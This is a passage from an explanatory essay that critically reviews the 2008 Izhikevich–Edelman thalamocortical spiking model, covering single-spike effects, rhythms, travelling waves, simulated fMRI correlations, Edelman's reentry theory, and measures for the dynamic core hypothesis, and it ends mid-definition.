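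In the rats, the effect depended on which neuron was stimulated. Houweling and Brecht found weak effects from cells that were probably excitatory, and stronger but more variable effects from cells that were probably inhibitory. Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008) stimulated single cells in the part of the thalamus that handles whisker signals, and the rats responded no more often than without stimulation. Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, concluded that inhibitory cells, and deep-layer cells that respond strongly to touch, have a disproportionate influence on detection. In the 2008 model, by contrast, a spike from any type of neuron in any location had much the same effect.

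This difference suggests that something other than sensitive dependence explains the rats' behaviour. If the cortex is chaotic, any small disturbance changes the course of its activity, but that activity also differs between any two trials without stimulation. A rat can therefore detect the stimulation only if the stimulation changes the activity in a consistent way that other parts of the brain can pick up. Bernardi and Lindner (2017), in *Optimal detection of single-cell stimulation*, showed how this could work. In their simulations, a simple detector matched the rats' performance if it gave slightly more weight to certain neurons, as training might cause the brain to do. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* (2021) also reproduces the finding that irregular stimulation is much easier to detect than regular stimulation, while the duration and strength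 of the stimulation make little difference.

Later experiments used light to activate a controlled number of neurons. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) trained mice to lick for a reward when they detected the activation of neurons in the barrel cortex. The mice needed about 14 activated neurons to notice, and performance levelled off at about 37. With practice they could detect fewer. These numbers are tiny compared with the millions of neurons in a mouse's cortex, but activating even 14 neurons adds far more than one spike.

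Dalgleish and colleagues also found that activating more neurons led to more suppression of the neurons around them, which kept the overall balance about the same as in spontaneous activity. Knauer and Stüttgen saw hints of this in two anaesthetised rats. When they made single neurons fire about five extra spikes, 20 of the 630 nearby units they recorded became more active and 30 became less active, where chance would produce about 31 changes in total. The average firing rate fell very slightly. Some compensation must occur if London and colleagues are right that each extra spike leads to 28 more, since firing would otherwise grow out of control. Such compensation is compatible with chaos, because a disturbance can still change which neurons fire, and when, even if the number that fire barely changes.

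The two interpretations are more compatible than they sound. In the 2008 model every spike counts, in that the exact course of activity would be different without it. But a spike can affect all later activity without carrying information the brain could use. The animal experiments support a role for small groups of neurons, and occasionally for a strong burst from one well-placed cell. None of them shows that an ordinary single spike in the cortex affects what an animal perceives or does.

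### Whether a chaotic network can respond reliably

Izhikevich and Edelman tested a network with no input. An awake brain receives input all the time, which could make its activity much more repeatable. If the same stimulus makes many neurons fire at the same moments in two runs, it can push the runs back towards the same state faster than the chaos separates them.

*Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the Blue Brain model of rat cortex, random release of transmitter at the synapses made two runs diverge quickly, because the network amplified the differences. But weak input like that from the thalamus temporarily suppressed the chaos, and the network produced spikes at reliable times. The input didn't have to dominate the circuit, which makes it more plausible that the effect happens in a living brain.

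Recordings from mice also show reliable responses. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded excitatory neurons while mice moved their whiskers against an object. More than 70 percent of the spikes came in periods of a few milliseconds after a touch. The spike count varied less from touch to touch than it would if the neurons fired at random, and often as little as is mathematically possible. Much of the variability in other experiments may therefore come from differences in what the animal is doing, which Hires and colleagues tracked closely. But most whisker signals enter the cortex in layer 4, so one would expect input to control firing most strongly there. Areas further from the senses could be less reliable.

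Some researchers doubt that chaos explains cortical variability. *The Dynamical Regime of Sensory Cortex* (Hennequin, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2018) accounts for the patterns in this variability with a stable network that keeps returning towards a single state set by the stimulus. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* (2013) describes stable networks that avoid runaway bursts but still respond to the stimulation of one cell, provided that neurons with many incoming connections tend to have few outgoing ones.

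The 2008 model could help distinguish between these possibilities. A researcher could give the simulated thalamus the same sequence of signals in two runs, add a spike to one of them, and see whether the runs still diverge. If they stayed similar while the signals lasted and diverged afterwards, the 400-millisecond result would apply only when no external signals are driving the network.

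## Rhythms, travelling waves and resting-state correlations

Izhikevich and Edelman tested the effect of a single spike and also compared the model's ongoing activity with brain recordings, looking at features ranging from the firing of single cells to slow correlations between distant regions. They write that these features "emerged spontaneously", but some follow fairly directly from the cells and connections they chose.

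### Firing rates

With no input or noise, the cells of the trained network fired at these average rates:

| Cell type | Layer | Spikes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramidal and non-basket | All | Typically 2 to 3 |
| Basket | 2/3 and 4 | 7 |
| Basket | 5 | Over 20, at times over 60 |
| Basket | 6 | 8 |

The pyramidal and non-basket cells fired irregularly, much like a Poisson process, in which a spike is equally likely at every moment regardless of when the last one occurred. Izhikevich and Edelman consider the rates similar to those that Swadlow recorded in the motor cortex of awake rabbits. Pyramidal cells fired slowest in layer 2/3, and basket cells fired fastest in layer 5. Izhikevich and Edelman describe basket cells in general as firing tens of spikes per second, but in their results only those in layer 5 did.

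Basket cells fire more than pyramidal cells, as expected, because Izhikevich and Edelman made them fast-spiking. Their firing rates also differ between layers, even though they have the same firing type in every layer, so the high rate in layer 5 presumably comes from the inputs those cells receive.

### Frequency bands

When many neurons become more and less active together at regular intervals, they produce a rhythm. Physiologists sort rhythms into bands by frequency. The boundaries in this table come from *Brain rhythms in cognition* (Keitel, Keitel and colleagues, 2025).

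| Band | Frequency | Length of one cycle | In the 2008 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 1–4 Hz | 250–1,000 ms | 1–3 Hz, across the network |
| Theta | 4–8 Hz | 125–250 ms | Not among the main rhythms |
| Alpha | 8–14 Hz | 71–125 ms | About 10 Hz, across the network |
| Beta | 14–30 Hz | 33–71 ms | About 20 Hz, in motor and somatosensory areas |
| Gamma | 30–120 Hz | 8–33 ms | 40–50 Hz, locally |

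These boundaries are a convention left over from early, insensitive EEG equipment. Keitel and colleagues note that the frequencies vary considerably between people, brain regions and tasks. A simulated 10 Hz rhythm therefore belongs to the alpha band by definition, but it may have a different cause from alpha in a human brain.

The simplest circuit that produces a rhythm consists of excitatory and inhibitory cells that connect to each other. The excitatory cells drive the inhibitory cells, which then silence them. The cycle restarts as the inhibition fades. The rhythm's frequency depends on the strength of the excitation, the delays along the axons and how long the inhibition lasts. A modeller sets the delays and the duration of the inhibition, and influences the excitation through the synapses. These choices can make a 40 Hz rhythm likely even if the program doesn't specify that frequency.

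### Why gamma almost disappears from the global signal

The basket cells often fired at intervals of 20 to 25 milliseconds, which corresponds to a gamma frequency of 40 to 50 Hz. In layers 2 to 4 they averaged only 7 spikes per second, so they must have fired a few spikes at these intervals and then paused. Together they generated strong local gamma rhythms, which appear as fast-moving waves in a film of the simulation.

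These rhythms had different phases in different places, so one patch of cortex could be at its peak while another was at its trough. When Izhikevich and Edelman averaged the signal over an area about a centimetre across, the peaks and troughs cancelled and gamma almost disappeared. Suppose the area contains *n* patches, which all oscillate with amplitude *A* but with unrelated phases. The average then has a typical amplitude of

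*A*<sub>average</sub> ≈ *A*/√*n*

If the phase of gamma varies independently across 100 patches, averaging them reduces its amplitude to a tenth and its power, which is proportional to the square of the amplitude, to a hundredth. A slow rhythm that is in phase across all the patches keeps its full amplitude, so it can dominate the average even if gamma is stronger in every patch.

Real cortex has a similar difference in coherence. According to *outline thalamocortical oscillations*, from CNRS (the French national research centre), slow rhythms are highly coherent across distance and fast ones much less so. Izhikevich and Edelman also point out that gamma is weaker in human EEG than in recordings from inside the brain, as their averaging would predict. This agreement is reasonable but not very specific to the model, because any fast rhythm with scattered phases would cancel in the same way,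 whatever cells produced it.

The total signal was therefore mostly delta and alpha. Delta is typical of sleep and alpha of restful waking, so the spectrum alone doesn't match the model to one state of a real brain.

### Whether white matter explains the regional rhythms

The model's rhythms varied by region. The regions corresponding to motor and somatosensory cortex had a strong beta rhythm at about 20 Hz, and human sensorimotor cortex is also known for beta. Izhikevich and Edelman call these regional differences "remarkable" and argue that they must come largely from the white matter, since the local circuit is the same everywhere.

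This is a good argument, but "must" is too strong. The regions began with the same local circuit, but their circuits may have differed by the time Izhikevich and Edelman measured the rhythms. STDP had been changing the excitatory synapses, including those within each region, for up to an hour of model time. If two regions received different patterns of spikes, their local synapses would have developed differently. White matter could then still be the original cause, but the immediate cause of the beta rhythm would be local. The thalamus is another possible source, since its fibres to the cortex also came from the brain scan and could vary between regions. Chance could also play a part, because most of the published results come from one trained network.

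A later model supports the general idea that long-distance wiring can create regional differences. Koller, Schirner and Ritter (2024), in *Human connectome topology directs cortical traveling waves and shapes frequency gradients*, represented each of 1,000 cortical regions by a single oscillator and gave all the oscillators the same natural frequency. They connected them with the average wiring from diffusion scans of 776 people. In such a model, the phase *θ<sub>i</sub>* of region *i* changes according to

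d*θ<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = *ω* + *K* Σ<sub>j</sub> *a<sub>ij</sub>* sin[*θ<sub>j</sub>*(*t* − *τ<sub>ij</sub>*) − *θ<sub>i</sub>*(*t*)]

where *ω* is the natural frequency, *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the strength of the connection from region *j*, *τ<sub>ij</sub>* is its delay and *K* sets the overall strength of coupling. The sum of a region's incoming connection strengths is its instrength, *S<sub>i</sub>*. If the regions are almost in step at a frequency Ω and all delays equal *τ*, the equation becomes approximately

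frequency of region *i* ≈ *ω* − *KS<sub>i</sub>* sin(Ω*τ*)

Each region receives slightly delayed signals, which slow its oscillation. A region with twice the instrength slows about twice as much. The average delay in Koller and colleagues' model was 23 milliseconds, which at 10 Hz gives Ω*τ* ≈ 1.45 radians and a sine of 0.99, so the slowing is close to its maximum. Without delays, the sine is zero and this slowing disappears.

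The full simulations mostly behaved this way, with lower frequencies in regions that had higher instrength. When Koller and colleagues shuffled the strengths among the existing connections or removed the delays, this pattern disappeared. White matter can therefore make identical regions oscillate at different frequencies, at least in a simple model.

But this doesn't explain the 20 Hz rhythm. Koller and colleagues set the natural frequency in advance and ran separate simulations for 10, 20 and 40 Hz, so they did not show one network producing alpha in some regions and beta in others. In their data, instrength rises from temporal and parietal areas towards frontal and occipital ones, which doesn't obviously explain why sensorimotor areas in particular would have a beta rhythm.

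The same kind of control would test the claim about the 2008 model. A researcher could shuffle which areas the long-distance fibres connect, keep the number of fibres and the distribution of delays the same, and train the network again. If beta still appeared in the sensorimotor regions, the pattern of white matter could not be the reason. If it moved or vanished, Izhikevich and Edelman would probably be right. Shuffling the fibres after training, while leaving the local synapses unchanged, would then show how much the effect had come to depend on those synapses. Comparing the two brains that Izhikevich and Edelman had scans of would also help, because a real effect of human wiring should put beta in roughly the same place in both.

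### Travelling waves

The rhythms rose and fell unevenly across the cortex. Waves of excitation kept appearing in different places, spreading and dying out. They extended up to a centimetre and moved at about 0.1 metres per second, so the largest would have taken about a tenth of a second to cross that distance.

The relation between these waves and the alpha rhythm is unclear. A 10 Hz wave that moves at 0.1 metres per second has a wavelength of one centimetre (speed divided by frequency). The model's cortex is four centimetres across, so waves this short would largely cancel in the total signal, as gamma does. The strong alpha in that signal therefore probably comes from activity that rises and falls together over longer distances.

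Izhikevich and Edelman found that their model's waves were similar in size and speed to waves in slices of cortex and in the visual cortex of anaesthetised rats, but slower than those in the motor cortex of monkeys and the visual cortex of turtles. In his 2009 lecture abstract, *Large scale model of the human brain*, Izhikevich writes that the model's rhythms and waves resemble recordings from mammals "including humans". The 2008 paper supports this for the rhythms, but its comparisons of wave speed do not include humans.

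The model is harder to compare with humans because all its distances are reduced fourfold. If the timing stays the same, a speed of 0.1 metres per second in the model becomes 0.4 at full scale. It isn't obvious which figure to use, because the delays also matter. The longest delay in the 2008 model is 20 milliseconds, shorter than Koller and colleagues' average of 23 milliseconds for a full-sized human brain. The model has human proportions, but its signals arrive as quickly as they would in a much smaller brain, so the unscaled comparison with rats is fairly reasonable and a direct comparison with human recordings is doubtful.

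Measured speeds vary so much that either speed would count as realistic. *Alpha oscillations and traveling waves* gives a range of 0.1 to 0.8 metres per second for waves within a single cortical region and 1 to 10 for waves across the whole brain. Local waves probably travel along thin fibres within the cortex, which lack the insulating myelin that speeds up signals in the white matter. Scalp recordings can also make a wave seem faster than it is, because each electrode picks up signals from distant as well as nearby places. For slow waves in sleep, *Synchronization of Isolated Downstates (K-Complexes) May Be Caused by Cortically-Induced Disruption* cites scalp measurements of 1.2 to 7 metres per second. The 2008 waves match local waves in cortex, but the measured range is so wide that a model's speed could be wrong by a factor of several and still fall within it.

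A more demanding test is whether a model has the features that produce travelling waves. Davis, Benigno and colleagues (2021), in *Spontaneous traveling waves naturally emerge from horizontal fiber time delays*, simulated more than a million spiking neurons on a sheet six millimetres square, at about the density of part of the marmoset's visual cortex. In one version, each neuron connected at random to others across the sheet. The network sustained its own activity, but significant waves were present only about 1 percent of the time. In a second version, neurons connected mostly to near neighbours, and spikes travelled at 0.2 metres per second. Waves were present about half the time, although the average firing rate barely changed.

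Davis and colleagues also tested local connections and conduction delays separately. With local connections but no delays, the activity had spatial structure but did not travel as regular waves. With delays but random connections, it had no large-scale structure. When the network had both local connections and delays, waves appeared over a wide range of realistic settings, and their speed depended on axonal conduction speed.

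This makes the waves in the 2008 model less surprising. Any model with mostly local wiring and realistic delays will probably produce waves, and if its local axons conduct at a few tenths of a metre per second, the waves will probably travel at about the right speed too. *Horizontal cortical connections shape intrinsic traveling waves into feature-selective motifs* estimates that roughly 80 percent of a cortical neuron's inputs arrive through such horizontal fibres. The waves are useful evidence that this part of the anatomy works as expected, but they don't show that the thalamus, the 22 cell types or the human white matter are modelled correctly.

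Davis and colleagues also found that scale affects how strongly waves control the neurons. In their large network, the peak of a wave raised the probability of a spike by only 2.3 percent, so few neurons took part in any one wave. In a smaller network with denser connections, it raised the probability by 26 percent, and the firing of neighbouring neurons was much more correlated. The large network has about 28,000 neurons per square millimetre, while the 2008 model has at most 100. The waves in the 2008 model are also visible directly in its spikes. Both facts suggest that its waves may control firing more strongly than waves do in awake cortex, though the irregular firing of its pyramidal cells is evidence against this. Measuring how much a wave changes the probability of a spike in the model would settle the question.

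Direction could tell researchers more than speed about the long-distance wiring. In Koller and colleagues' model, waves travelled from regions with low instrength to regions with high instrength, from temporal and parietal areas towards frontal and occipital ones. In a more realistic version with separate excitatory and inhibitory populations, only 42 percent of waves followed this route. Sato (2022), in *Cortical traveling waves reflect state-dependent hierarchical sequencing of local regions*, also used human wiring and found both waves across the whole cortex and local waves smaller than 50 millimetres. The largest waves in the 2008 model would be about 40 millimetres at full scale, so they resemble Sato's local waves. Izhikevich and Edelman report no waves across the whole cortex.

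Recordings don't show a single direction of wave travel that a model should reproduce. *Multiscale dynamical characterization of cortical brain states* (2025) reports that slow waves in the intact brain tend to start in frontal cortex and move backwards, although they also take many other routes. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025) describes spontaneous waves with random origins and directions, whereas waves triggered by visual input have similar origins and directions each time. Izhikevich and Edelman describe their model's waves as appearing at various locations and do not report a preferred direction. Because the model has human long-distance wiring, it would be useful to map where its waves start.

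### The simulated fMRI signal

Izhikevich and Edelman's last comparison concerns activity over minutes. When people lie in a scanner with nothing to do, some distant regions become more and less active together, while others tend to move in opposite directions. In 2005 Michael Fox and colleagues described two large networks of the second kind. One was the default mode network, whose activity usually falls when a person begins a demanding task, and the other was a set of regions whose activity usually rises. Izhikevich and Edelman followed their method:

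1. They computed a signal for each voxel of the simulated cortical surface.
2. They filtered the signals to keep frequencies between 0.01 and 0.1 Hz, or cycles of 10 to 100 seconds.
3. They chose a seed region in the posterior cingulate, which is part of the default mode network in humans.
4. They calculated the correlation between the seed's signal and every other voxel's, and coloured positive correlations red and negative ones blue.

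The first step requires a rule for turning neural activity into a blood-oxygen signal. *Simulated local field potential (LFP) and blood-oxygen-level dependent (BOLD)* uses one that adds up the neurons' currents to get the field potential, but squares each neuron's current before adding to get the fMRI signal. Opposite currents in two neurons cancel in the field potential, but both contribute to the simulated fMRI signal. A local gamma rhythm could therefore affect an fMRI signal even though it almost disappears from a large-scale electrical signal. A different rule could produce a different fMRI map from the same spikes.

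The resulting map contained several clusters of voxels positively or negatively correlated with the seed. Izhikevich and Edelman found that it resembled human maps and the results of an earlier theoretical study by Honey and colleagues. They describe the pattern as slow oscillations, with frontal and parietal regions in opposite phases. But random noise also rises and falls slowly when filtered to keep only 0.01 to 0.1 Hz, so the slow fluctuations alone don't show that the network has a slow rhythm.

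Such slow signals also contain little independent information. A signal with a bandwidth of 0.09 Hz provides roughly 2 × 0.09 × *T* independent values in *T* seconds. Five minutes of activity, which would take about five hours to compute on Izhikevich and Edelman's cluster, would provide about 54. By chance, two unrelated voxels would often have a correlation of 0.14 in either direction, and occasionally 0.27. Half an hour of activity would reduce these figures to about 0.06 and 0.11. A map with thousands of voxels would contain many weak positive and negative correlations even if the regions were unrelated. Running the model several times from different starting states would show which clusters are reliable.

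### The dispute over the global signal

Negative correlations can also come from the way researchers process the data. The global signal is the average over all voxels at each moment. In people, it partly reflects breathing, heartbeat and head movement, so many researchers subtract each voxel's share of it, a step called global signal regression. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the signal of voxel *i*, measured from its own average over time, and *g* is the global signal, what remains is

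*e<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>* − *β<sub>i</sub>g*

where *β<sub>i</sub>* is the value that makes *e<sub>i</sub>* uncorrelated with *g*. The values of *β<sub>i</sub>* always average exactly 1, so the remaining signals of all voxels add up to zero at every moment. The covariances between a seed and all the voxels, including the seed itself, therefore also add up to zero. Since the seed's covariance with itself is positive, some of the others have to be negative.

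Removing the global signal can have a large effect on correlations. If a brain consists of two equally large networks with signals *A* and *B* of equal variance, the global signal is (*A* + *B*)/2. Subtracting it leaves (*A* − *B*)/2 in the first network and (*B* − *A*)/2 in the second. These signals have a correlation of −1, even if *A* and *B* originally had a correlation of 0.9.

In 2009 Kevin Murphy and Michael Fox each led a paper on this problem. They agreed on the mathematics, but Murphy advised against global signal regression, while Fox argued that it could be useful. Their joint paper, *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity* (Murphy and Fox, 2017), sets out what they agree on. The procedure forces some correlations to be negative in each person, but it doesn't determine where they appear or whether they appear in the same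 places across a group. Some studies have found opposing networks in humans without it. In one comparison of fMRI with electrodes on the surface of the brain, both methods found negative correlations, but global signal regression also produced some in the fMRI data that the electrodes did not detect. Murphy and Fox conclude that whether to use the procedure depends on the research question, partly because the global signal also contains real neural activity.

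This matters for the 2008 model because Izhikevich and Edelman say they followed the 2005 study, in which Fox and colleagues removed the global signal. Izhikevich and Edelman do not mention the global signal in their main text, which refers to the appendix for how they collected the signals. If they removed it, negative correlations were guaranteed somewhere on the map, and only their location could be evidence about the model. The negative correlations are more interesting if they left it in, because uncorrected human data are mostly positively correlated.

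A simulated brain has no heartbeat, breathing or head movement, so the usual reason for removing the global signal doesn't apply. There is still a case for processing simulated and human data the same way when comparing them. The best approach would be to make the correlation map both with and without removing the global signal, which takes very little computing once the simulation has run.

### What "emerged spontaneously" means

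Izhikevich and Edelman use "emerged spontaneously" for features they did not explicitly build into the model. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics*, a later review, likewise lists the model's delta, alpha and beta waves among its "emergent phenomena". Both descriptions are accurate in the sense that no equation contains a 10 Hz clock or a command to start a wave. But a feature can emerge in this sense and still be very likely given the parameters, and the model's results differ a lot in how likely the parameters made them.

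Local gamma is probably the closest to being built in. The model has fast-spiking basket cells that inhibit their neighbours through fast GABA<sub>A</sub> receptors, and physiologists already thought that such circuits produce gamma. The waves are similar, since local connections and delays can produce them in a much simpler network. A physiologist in 2008 would have learned little about the cortex from either result, but if the model had failed to produce them, that would have suggested something was wrong with it.

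The whole-network alpha and delta rhythms are harder to trace to particular parameters. Izhikevich and Edelman had seen both in simpler spiking networks, so the detailed anatomy may not be necessary for them. The 20 Hz rhythm in the sensorimotor regions is the best candidate for a result that was not obvious from the parameters, because those regions have the same local circuit as the rest. The shuffling control is also most important for this result.

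### Resemblance and quantitative fit

Most of these comparisons are between a simulated number and a measured range, or between two pictures. Izhikevich and Edelman say that their model's fMRI map resembles human maps but give no figure for how closely. Later researchers usually report one. Koller and colleagues compared their model with magnetic recordings from 80 people at rest, using the strength of synchrony between each pair of brain regions. The best correlations between model and data were 0.56 to 0.59, depending on the frequency band, so the model accounted for about a third of the variation.

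Even such a correlation depends on how synchrony is measured. Signals from one source can reach several sensors at once and make regions look synchronised when they are not. When Koller and colleagues used a measure that ignores synchrony without a time lag, the correlation fell to 0.46 for alpha, 0.36 for beta and 0.14 for gamma. A correlation of 0.14 accounts for only 2 percent of the variation. Two maps could easily look alike despite differences of this kind.

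A high correlation can also mean little if researchers obtained it by fitting the model to the data. *Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states* describes networks of up to 20 billion neurons and reports correlations of about 0.98 between simulated and measured fMRI signals in the thalamus, but the researchers adjusted the currents into the simulated neurons until the signals matched. The better test is how well the rest of the simulated brain matches the measured signals when the fitted thalamus drives it. In *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, the researchers also chose the strength of the connections between areas partly by comparing the results with human fMRI.

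The 2008 model has an advantage here because Izhikevich and Edelman do not describe adjusting it to match anyone's fMRI. One of the two brain scans they used was Izhikevich's own, so they could have recorded his resting activity and tested whether the model with his white matter predicted his correlations better than it predicted someone else's.

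## Reentry and the dynamic core: definitions and tests

Activity in distant regions of the 2008 model rose and fell together, but this doesn't show that the regions were exchanging signals, since another region could have driven them. Edelman's theory of consciousness is about that exchange. In the late 1970s, he proposed that areas of the cortex and thalamus coordinate their activity through two-way signaling, which he called reentry. Twenty years later, he and Giulio Tononi added a claim about what kind of activity reentry must produce for a brain to be conscious, and proposed ways to measure it. A simulation that records every spike is well suited to those measurements.

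### What counts as reentry

Edelman wanted to explain how the brain combines information that it handles in separate places. Some visual areas respond mainly to colour and others to shape or motion, yet a person who watches a red aeroplane pass a grey cloud sees two objects, each with its own colour, shape and movement. Neuroscientists call explaining this the binding problem, and it is hard because no single area seems to collect all the features. Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, argues that areas responding to the same object keep exciting one another until their activity is correlated in time, and that this correlation links the object's features. The correlation also strengthens the connections between those areas, so they link up more readily the next time.

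Reentry has to be fast, because Edelman puts the time for perceptual integration at 50 to 500 milliseconds. The longest axonal delay in the 2008 model is 20 milliseconds, so a round trip between areas involves at most 40 milliseconds of travel. Up to a dozen round trips fit in half a second, even between the most distant areas, or somewhat fewer once the cells' response times are included. The model's delays therefore don't prevent reentry.

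In reentry, two brain areas exchange signals along many paths at once, and neither area controls the other. This differs from feedback because there is no target and no error to correct. A thermostat, for example, uses feedback when it compares a room's temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference. Edelman and Gally (2013), in *Reentry*, add that the signals acquire their meaning through experience rather than having one fixed in advance.

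Edelman and Gally define reentry more narrowly than recurrence, which covers any wiring that loops back on itself, such as two neighbouring neurons that excite each other. For reentry, a localised population of excitatory neurons has to stimulate a second such population at the same time as the second stimulates the first, although no individual neuron needs a partner that connects back to it. By this definition, the loop between the thalamic relay cells and the reticular nucleus is recurrent but not reentrant, because reticular cells are inhibitory. Edelman's 1993 definition was looser and allowed reentry through the basal ganglia and the cerebellum, where many of the cells along the way are also inhibitory.

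Later authors often drop these distinctions. *Unifying biophysical consciousness theories with MaxCon* treats reentry as another name for reverberant, recurrent or feedback processing, and notes that recurrent wiring exists at almost every level of the nervous system, including the circuits that generate rhythmic movements. If reentry means only this, it is nearly useless as a criterion for consciousness, because almost any nervous tissue would meet it.

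*Towards neuro-inspired symbolic models of cognition* makes a different complaint, that reentry is too abstract to map onto experimental results and that nobody has observed the neural events behind it. This goes too far, because Edelman describes experiments in which similar stimuli produced correlated oscillations in the two halves of a cat's brain. The correlations disappeared when experimenters cut the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. This is good evidence that two-way fibres can synchronize distant areas, but much weaker evidence that the synchrony matters for perception, since Edelman and Gally report that people without an intact callosum are nearly normal.

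### Shifting spikes and cutting connections

In a simulation, an experimenter can disrupt reentry without changing anything else. Edelman reviews several early simulations. In one, neurons that responded to bars moving in the same direction synchronised within a fraction of a second, which separated a moving figure from a background with the same texture. The correlations disappeared when the modellers disrupted the reentrant connections. A larger model, with nine visual areas for form, colour and motion, used the same mechanism to distinguish two objects without any area controlling the others.

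In the second part of *Neural dynamics in a model of the thalamocortical system*, Lumer, Edelman and Tononi (1997) tested the role of synchrony by perturbing the timing of spikes while leaving the connections in place. Cutting a connection removes input and also changes when the remaining input arrives, whereas moving a spike by a few milliseconds changes only the timing. If the network then responds differently, the change in timing must be the cause. But this tests synchrony rather than reentry as such, because two areas can also synchronise when a third drives them both.

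The clearest test of reentry itself came from Darwin VIII, a robot that Seth, McKinstry and colleagues built at the Neurosciences Institute and described in *Visual binding through reentrant connectivity and dynamic synchronization in a brain-based device* (2004). Its simulated nervous system had 28 areas, 53,450 units and about 1.7 million connections, according to the team's short paper *Visual binding, reentry, and neuronal synchrony in a physically situated brain-based device*. Each unit stood for a group of neurons and had a firing rate and a phase, which represented the timing of the group's activity. Units with similar phases counted as synchronous.

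The team's patent, *Mobile brain-based device for use in a real world environment* (Seth, McKinstry and colleagues, 2009), sets out the experiment:

1. The robot explored an enclosure with pairs of coloured shapes on two walls. One shape, such as a red diamond, was the target. The others were a red square and a green diamond, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough to identify the target.
2. During 15 to 20 minutes of training, the robot approached the shapes about 24 times. When it came close, a speaker near the target played a tone, and the robot turned towards the sound by reflex.
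3. The tone also activated a value system, a simulated area that responds to important events. Some connections grew stronger if they led to units in phase with this area and weaker if they led to units out of phase with it.
4. The team then turned the speakers off and measured how much of the time the robot kept the target in the centre of its view.

The team did this with three versions of the network for each of four targets, and the robots tracked every target more than 80 percent of the time. Early in training, the value system became active only when the tone played, but later it became active as soon as the target came into view.

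Seth and colleagues then cut some of the excitatory connections between areas, so that signals could travel through the visual system only in the forward direction. Tracking became significantly worse, whether they made the cuts before training or only for the test. The typical correlation between the phases of different areas fell from 0.36 in intact networks to 0.21 with cuts made only for the test, and to 0.17 with cuts made before training.

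Removing excitatory connections also reduces total activity, which might by itself make a robot perform badly. To compensate, Seth and colleagues amplified the output of two visual areas. This makes the result much more convincing, although amplification restores the amount of activity but not necessarily its pattern.

Seth and colleagues conclude that reentry is essential for performing the task better than chance. This is plausible for their network but doesn't show that the task itself requires reentry. A network with purely forward connections could pick out a red diamond if it had units that responded only to red and diagonal lines together. Every unit in Darwin VIII also had a built-in phase, which made synchrony easy for the network to use. In the 2008 model, synchrony has to come from the timing of individual spikes. Cutting the connections in one direction in that model would be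 a harder test, but Izhikevich and Edelman report no such experiment in their main text.

### Primary consciousness

Edelman distinguished primary consciousness, which is awareness of a scene in the present, from higher-order consciousness, which includes a concept of oneself and of the past and future. In his theory, primary consciousness arises when reentry links current perception with a memory of earlier categories and how good or bad they turned out to be for the animal. The brain sorts incoming signals into objects and events and matches them against this memory. Edelman called the result "the remembered present".

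Value, in this sense, involves no conscious judgement. Darwin III, an earlier simulated creature with one eye and a jointed arm, had the built-in value "seeing is better than not seeing". Whenever an object strongly stimulated the centre of its retina, the program strengthened the synapses that had recently been active. The eye learned to follow moving objects, although no part of the program specified how. When Edelman and his colleagues removed the value networks, the creature's behaviour no longer converged on anything useful.

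The 2008 model has the wiring for reentry. Signals run both ways between its cortex and thalamus, and the traced fibres connect cortical areas with one another. The scan didn't show the fibres' direction. Edelman and Gally say that tracer studies of a few long-distance bundles suggest that most, but not all, run in both directions. A tracing algorithm can start at either end of a bundle, so it would tend to produce connections both ways. The model may therefore have somewhat more reentrant wiring than a real cortex, apart from the small bundles that the scan missed. The excitatory cells in all these areas also keep firing without input, so connected populations stimulate one another, which is enough for reentry by the 2013 definition.

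But the network perceives nothing in the published runs, because it receives no sensory signals to sort into objects and events. The simulated dopamine system could represent value, but no event in these runs is good or bad for the network. Its synapses keep traces of earlier activity, but random minis set off that activity. A dreaming person also receives little input and is still conscious, but has years of earlier perception to draw on, which the network lacks. By Edelman's own theory, then, the network does not have primary consciousness in these runs.

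Darwin VIII has almost the opposite combination. Its neurons are crude, but it perceives objects, and after training its value system responds to the sight of a target, which is a simple form of value-laden memory. Seth and colleagues present the robot as a solution to the binding problem and do not suggest that it is conscious. Yet Edelman's requirements, taken literally, come close to counting it as conscious. Anyone who finds this implausible needs a further condition, and an obvious candidate is a condition on the activity itself.

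### The dynamic core hypothesis

Anaesthesia also suggests that reentry isn't enough for consciousness. Propofol, a common anaesthetic, produces slow, highly synchronous oscillations across the brain, which Edelman and Gally attribute to reentry between the cortex and thalamus. So reentrant signalling continues, and may even become more uniform, while the patient is unconscious. In their view, synchrony this widespread prevents different areas from doing different things, and consciousness depends on such differences.

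Tononi and Edelman (1998), in *Consciousness and complexity*, had turned this idea into a hypothesis with two parts:

- A group of neurons contributes directly to conscious experience only if it belongs to a functional cluster, spread over many areas, that reentry in the thalamocortical system integrates within hundreds of milliseconds.
- This cluster has to be highly differentiated, as high values of neural complexity would indicate.

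They called such a cluster the dynamic core. It is a process rather than a place, since a group of neurons can belong to it at one moment and not at the next. The first part of the hypothesis reflects the unity of experience. A person sees a whole scene, for example, and can't choose to see only its left half. The second part reflects the variety of experience. In an abstract in the Swartz Foundation's *Toward Animal Models of Attention and Consciousness*, Tononi describes this variety as the ability to enter any of countless conscious states in a fraction of a second.

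Seth and Bayne (2022), in *Theories of consciousness*, still list the dynamic core as a separate theory from integrated information theory, which Tononi developed later and which identifies consciousness with a system's cause–effect structure. Under the earlier, more modest hypothesis, a conscious brain needs integration and complexity, but neither is equated with an amount of experience.

### Measuring a functional cluster

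The measures for both parts of the hypothesis come from information theory. Their basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about what state something is in:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*

where *p* is the probability of each possible state of *X*. A unit that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and a unit that never changes has an entropy of 0. Three unrelated units that are each on half the time have eight equally likely joint states, so together their entropy is 3 bits.

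Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the state of one part, *A*, reduces the uncertainty about another part, *B*:

*MI*(*A*; *B*) = *H*(*A*) + *H*(*B*) − *H*(*AB*)

Integration extends this to any number of units. It is the difference between the units' separate entropies and the entropy of the whole:

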